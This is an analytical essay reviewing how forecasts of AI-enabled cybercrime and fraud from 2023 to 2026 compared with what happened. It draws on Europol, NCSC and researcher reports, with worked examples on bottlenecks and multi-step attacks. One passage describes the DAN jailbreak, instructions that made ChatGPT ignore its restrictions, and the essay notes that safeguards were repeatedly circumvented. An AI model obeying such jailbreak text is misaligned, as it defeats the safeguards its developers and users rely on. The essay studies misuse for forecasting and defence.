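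Some forecasters treated proof that a model could do something harmful as evidence that criminals were already doing it. In March 2023, Europol wrote that malicious actors had quickly exploited ChatGPT to create malware, citing a blog post by the security company Check Point. But the post described a demonstration in which Check Point's own researchers carried out an attack, from the spear phishing email to a program that accepted remote commands in English.

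Demonstrations of attacks made the threat seem closer than it was. Almost a year later, the state-backed hackers whom Microsoft and OpenAI caught were still using language models mainly for research, translation and short scripts. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not that it is cheaper or more reliable than criminals' existing methods.

Still, if police wait for victims before warning anyone, the warning will always come too late for those victims. Striking laboratory results appeared in April 2026, about five months before British officials saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Demonstrations can give useful warning of possible misuse, though they are poor evidence of when it will happen.

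### Twice the replies, a quarter more money

Another habit was to focus on one step of a crime that AI made easier and ignore the step that limits the whole operation. Europol expected criminals to produce phishing and online fraud on a much larger scale because ChatGPT could write the messages, but its argument didn't cover how they would collect the money. Hughes and colleagues consider cashing out, administration and dealing with customers a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses, partly because police and banks work to make these tasks harder.

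Suppose a gang receives 1,000 replies to its scam emails each month, 2% of the people who reply agree to pay, and the average payment is $5,000. The gang can move only 25 payments a month before banks freeze the accounts it uses. Its monthly income is

income = average payment × the smaller of (replies × share who agree to pay) and (payments it can cash out)

| Replies | People who agree to pay | Payments it can cash out | Payments collected | Income |
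|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 25 | 20 | $100,000 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 25 | 25 | $125,000 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 25 | 25 | $125,000 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 50 | 40 | $200,000 |

If a language model doubles the replies, the gang earns only 25% more, and doubling them again adds nothing. The gang can double its original income only if it also finds more accounts.

Legitimate programmers have faced a similar limit. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which AI agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

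A forecaster could reply that criminals adapt to bottlenecks. If 40 people are willing to pay but the gang can move only 25 payments, it can take the largest ones. If those average $7,000, its income rises by 75% instead of 25%, to $175,000. The gang also has a reason to recruit more people with bank accounts, since each extra payment it can move is worth thousands of dollars. Ignoring the bottleneck therefore causes a larger error in a forecast for next year than in one for the next decade.

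### What criminals already had

Forecasters also tended to compare a criminal who has a language model with one who has no tools or help. Europol wrote that before language models, deceptive messages were "something criminals would have to produce on their own". But fraudsters already had templates and ready-made kits, and the scam compounds of Southeast Asia had prepared scripts and forced labour.

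Some forecasts counted everything a model did for a criminal as uplift, even when it replaced something that worked just as well. In a May 2025 essay, Malcolm Murray asked where all the AI-enabled cybercrime was, since cybersecurity experts in a study he ran the year before had forecast large increases by then. One of the explanations he found most plausible was that cybercrime was already efficient and very profitable. Gangs that rent out ransomware at high margins have little reason to rebuild their business around a new tool.

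However, the price comparison can change as models get cheaper, so a forecaster who was wrong about 2025 because they ignored cheap labour in 2023 may be less wrong about 2030.

### Who gains most

Many forecasters assumed that beginners would gain the most. Europol called GPT-4 "an invaluable resource" for a potential criminal with little technical knowledge, because it could fix programming mistakes. On the forums, however, beginners often could not tell which part of the code had failed. Up to the end of 2025, most of the people who benefited could already program.

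One source of the error is that a large relative gain can be small in absolute terms. Suppose AI raises beginners' success rate from one to five per 1,000 attempted attacks, and skilled attackers' from 200 to 240. The beginners' rate rises fivefold and the skilled attackers' by only a fifth, but for every 1,000 attempts by each group, AI adds 40 successful attacks by skilled attackers and four by beginners.

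The assumption is more reasonable if there are very many beginners. In this example, beginners would account for more of the additional attacks than skilled attackers if they made over ten times as many attempts. The amateurs' break-ins of 2026 suggest that the assumption also became more reasonable once agents could run code and correct their own errors.

### Defences that stand still

A forecast can also be too high because it counts improvements by attackers but not by defenders. In January 2024, the NCSC acknowledged that defensive uses of AI would offset part of the threat, but wrote that "more work is required" to understand how much, so its table of uplift covered only attackers' expected gains. A reader could easily mistake those gains for an increase in successful attacks.

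Defenders had already begun to respond. Europol's 2023 report describes DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a set of instructions that made ChatGPT ignore its restrictions. OpenAI quickly blocked it and users wrote new versions, but Europol noted that none worked when it finished the report.

Assuming that defences will stay the same is more reasonable for organisations that are slow to install security updates. The NCSC observed that attackers were already exploiting flaws sooner after fixes came out. If a company takes months to install a fix, its defences against that flaw don't improve in the meantime, so a forecast that assumes constant defences may describe its risk well.

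### Who gains from alarm

Many early warnings relied on companies that sell protection against misuse. Europol's 2023 report cited Check Point on malware, the security company WithSecure on fraudulent emails, and NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites, on disinformation. This habit was most misleading when people repeated a striking number without its context. SlashNext reported a 1,265% increase in the phishing it had detected, and other people repeated the figure as a measure of ChatGPT's effect.

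Other forecasters had different reasons to sound alarmed. Hughes and colleagues argue that frightening scenarios about extremely powerful AI can help AI companies by attracting investors and encouraging regulation that only large companies can afford to follow. Police and intelligence agencies have no such commercial motive, but the public is likely to blame them more for missing an attack than for warning of one that never came. Sceptics have incentives too, since a researcher known for calling AI overhyped would find it awkward to say that it had become dangerous.

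Having something to gain from a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Security companies investigate real attacks and have data that academics lack. In forecasts of AI capabilities, the people with the most to gain from excitement were also among the most accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, while independent experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the public had all expected too little.

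### Forecasting from the model of the day

Forecasts that were too low often assumed that the current model's limits would persist. OpenAI's testers reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 was bad at identifying targets for manipulation and using recent information. They were right, but their finding soon became a poor guide to the threat because GPT-4o, released in May 2024, could profile most targets accurately from web searches.

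Even forecasters who expected improvement could easily have expected too little. Scores on the Cybench hacking exercises had risen from 12.5% to about 20% by early 2025, and they reached 60% later that year. Adding another 7.5 points to the early 2025 score would have given a forecast of 27.5%, and multiplying it by 1.6 again would have given 32%.

Studying the current model is still useful because a company about to release a model needs to know what it can do. Predicting that later models will be better is safe but not very helpful unless the forecaster specifies how much better and by when. Europol correctly expected "inevitable improvements", but that prediction was too vague for anyone to plan a budget around.

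Forecasters made a related mistake when they considered only text. Europol tested ChatGPT when it took in only text and produced only text or code, so Europol's examples were mostly things a person could read or run. The fraudsters who robbed Arup used fake video and audio. More importantly, AI agents turned models' text into actions, such as opening a file or trying a password. Someone who considered only the models' writing would have foreseen better phishing emails but not the automated break-ins of 2026.

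In Europol's defence, it stated its scope clearly, had already published a separate report on deepfakes, and could test one product more thoroughly than it could have tested every kind of AI. Deepfakes also turned out to account for a small part of reported losses, despite a few spectacular cases.

The NCSC made a different mistake about how AI would develop. It expected advanced attacks to depend on scarce training data, and wrote in January 2024 that the barriers to automating target research, social engineering and malware on a large scale were "all primarily related to data". It also predicted a cycle in which attackers would steal data, use them to train better AI, and then steal more. But general-purpose language models already learn a great deal about code and computer networks from their ordinary training, so attackers could use somebody else's model instead of training their own.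 The NCSC's assumption holds for many specialised AI systems, such as card fraud detectors, which have to learn from examples of card fraud. Its forecast was still right about 2024, when advanced uses remained rare.

### New crimes, old crimes

Looking for new kinds of crime can draw attention away from old ones that are growing. Europol, for example, predicted that dark AI might become a key criminal business. Its report made several predictions, but Computing's *Europol*, a news article about it, put this one in the headline. The dark AI market turned out to be mostly repackaged chatbots. Meanwhile, reported losses from investment fraud, which is much older than computers, grew by $4 billion between 2023 and 2025. AI's share of that growth is unknown, but police looking for a new criminal industry could have missed the many scam workers who used ordinary ChatGPT.

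The UK government avoided this mistake. In one of the better forecasts of the period, it predicted that by 2025 generative AI would be more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones.

It is still worth thinking about new crimes. Police already have some procedures for fraud, but an unfamiliar crime can go unnoticed for months because nobody is looking for it. The UK government was also almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge. Propaganda written for chatbots to repeat is close to being one, since the British paper mentioned corrupting training data only as a way to attack digital systems.

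### What two quiet years can prove

Forecasters can also underestimate misuse by treating a quiet period as proof of safety. There is no good example of this from 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old, but there is a later one. Hughes and colleagues summed up their main advice to industry, governments and police as "don't panic", based on forum data up to 10 July 2026. The NCSC dates the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. Hughes and colleagues did not claim that the danger had passed, and they warned that a major innovation could still spread beyond a small group. But a reader who remembered only the advice would have had a false sense of security within weeks.

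A short calculation shows how little a quiet period proves. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI will never cause a wave of cybercrime and that each year brings a 20% chance of one. Even in the dangerous case, the chance of two quiet years in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. After two quiet years, the probability that AI is safe in this sense is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64) = 61%

so it has risen only from 50% to 61%. The quiet years prove even less if the danger grows as models improve. If the chance of a wave is 2% in the first year, 5% in the second and much higher after that, two quiet years raise the probability of safety only to 52%.

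People who found 2023 and 2024 reassuring were partly right. The absence of a wave of misuse in those years was strong evidence against forecasts that had predicted one for that period, but weak evidence about what later models would do.

### Forecasts of capability

Forecasts of AI capabilities mostly erred in the opposite direction from early warnings about crime. Todd gives these examples, several from a panel that made its forecasts in 2025.

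| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, again above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
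| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

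Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that, at low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A model scoring 4% still looks useless, but a few more doublings would take it most of the way to 100%.

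At least one capability forecast was too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described unusually fast progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. Both had worked on the scenario and so were grading their own predictions, but they concluded that they had overestimated the speed of progress.

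Todd and most other forecasters were also right not to expect AI to have large effects on economic output or employment by 2026. Of the things they got right, this matters most for misuse. People could be badly wrong about how quickly AI would improve and still correctly expect its effects to arrive slowly.

### Why capability ran ahead of harm

Crimes that take several steps can explain how forecasters underestimated AI and overestimated early harm at the same time. Suppose an AI agent must complete all five steps of an attack without help. If it has the same chance of success at each step, and one failure ends the attack, its chance of completing the attack is the chance for a single step raised to the fifth power.

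| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

When an agent succeeds at each step 50% of the time, a researcher can easily produce an impressive demonstration of any single step, and people who see it may expect a wave of attacks. But the agent completes only three attacks in 100. At 80% per step, it completes about ten times as many. Anyone used to failed attacks would find the change sudden, even though the agent had improved steadily. A skilled person can repair the failed steps by hand, which helps explain why experienced users benefited before beginners did.

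Real attacks are messier than this, and an agent can often retry a step. Murray makes a similar point without numbers. Tests had mostly shown that AI was good at the early stages of an attack, such as writing a phishing email or malware, and little was known about the later stages. In May 2025 he concluded that AI might need to handle a whole task before people adopted it widely. The agents that spread in autumn 2026 came much closer to doing that than chatbots had, which supports his explanation.

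Research on how technologies spread suggests a further delay between a tool that works and a business that uses it well. Murray compares criminals to factory owners, who took decades to redesign their factories around electricity. Hughes and colleagues describe a six-part model of how a new criminal use of technology develops:

- The conditions that make it possible have to exist.
- Somebody has to overcome the barriers to entry, such as skill.
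- Criminals compete to find a way of doing it on a large scale.
- Bottlenecks hold back its growth.
- It grows further if defenders are absent or ineffective.
- Eventually it reaches saturation, for example because too many criminals are chasing the same victims.

The early forecasts focused on barriers to entry and mostly left out other factors, including saturation. Saturation may already be affecting some schemes, such as the AI-written blogs whose owners complained of falling income.

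Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply the same reasoning to society as a whole. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast society is transformed will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find a better way to run them. The essay announces a new research organisation founded on this view, so it states the view more than it tests it. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the view at length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

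Criminals may not face the same delays, since they need no regulator's approval and can ignore privacy law. Murray thought slow adoption was unlikely to explain the lack of AI-enabled cybercrime, because ChatGPT had gained a million users in five days and cybercriminals spend much of their lives online. But reorganising a business around a chatbot can take years, even though trying one takes a minute. Hughes and colleagues also point out that criminal start-ups have no outside investors, share knowledge badly and risk arrest and theft by competitors. These pressures make experiments expensive and end many of them early.

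Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended tasks. This may explain why hacking changed before fraud did. An agent that tries a password learns at once whether it worked and can try another. A scammer may not know for weeks whether a conversation is going well, and one mistake can lose the victim for good.

### Three rival explanations

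Forecasting habits may not fully explain why early harm fell short of the warnings. AI companies' safeguards may have prevented the harm, it may have gone unmeasured, or the forecasts may have been right but early.

There is little sign that criminals who used models without safeguards did much more damage than those who used ChatGPT, as they should have if safeguards were the reason misuse fell short of predictions. The unrestricted models of 2023 and 2024 were also weaker, though, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safeguards. Murray rated safeguards as an implausible explanation by 2025, because people kept finding ways around them, and downloadable models such as DeepSeek were not far behind the best commercial ones. A summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by the law firm Hogan Lovells says that current safeguards do not reliably prevent harm. The forum studies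 found that safeguards did frustrate beginners who wanted malicious code, so they are probably part of the explanation for hacking. They explain much less about fraud, because a chatbot can't detect that a polite message in Portuguese is part of a scam.

Large harms from AI are less likely to have gone unnoticed than small ones. Suppose that AI had caused half of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Losses from everything else would then have been about $10.4 billion, almost exactly the total for 2022, so they would have had to stop growing when ChatGPT came out, after two years of rapid growth. That is possible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. If AI had caused a tenth of the losses, the rest would still have grown by about 22% a year since 2022, compared with 27% for the total, and nobody would have noticed anything odd. Harm that produces no complaints, such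 as spying or a slow loss of trust in the news, could be larger without appearing in these figures.

The claim that the forecasts were right but early fits some crimes much better than others. It fits hacking by beginners fairly well, since several people with modest skills reportedly succeeded in 2026. Phishing doesn't fit yet, because it still showed no lasting surge more than three years after the warnings. A prediction without a date can always be defended as early, so the claim needs a limit. One reasonable test is whether the harm eventually happens in the way the forecaster described.

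A little-noticed prediction in the NCSC's assessment of January 2024 passes that test. The NCSC thought AI was highly likely to make it harder to fix known flaws in time, because attackers would find vulnerable devices more quickly and precisely. In autumn 2026, agents found exposed passwords and unprotected connections within minutes, much as the NCSC had predicted. But the assessment mostly emphasised phishing. An organisation that followed it closely might have spent 2024 teaching staff to recognise suspicious emails, when installing updates and closing exposed connections would have prepared it better for the attacks of 2026.
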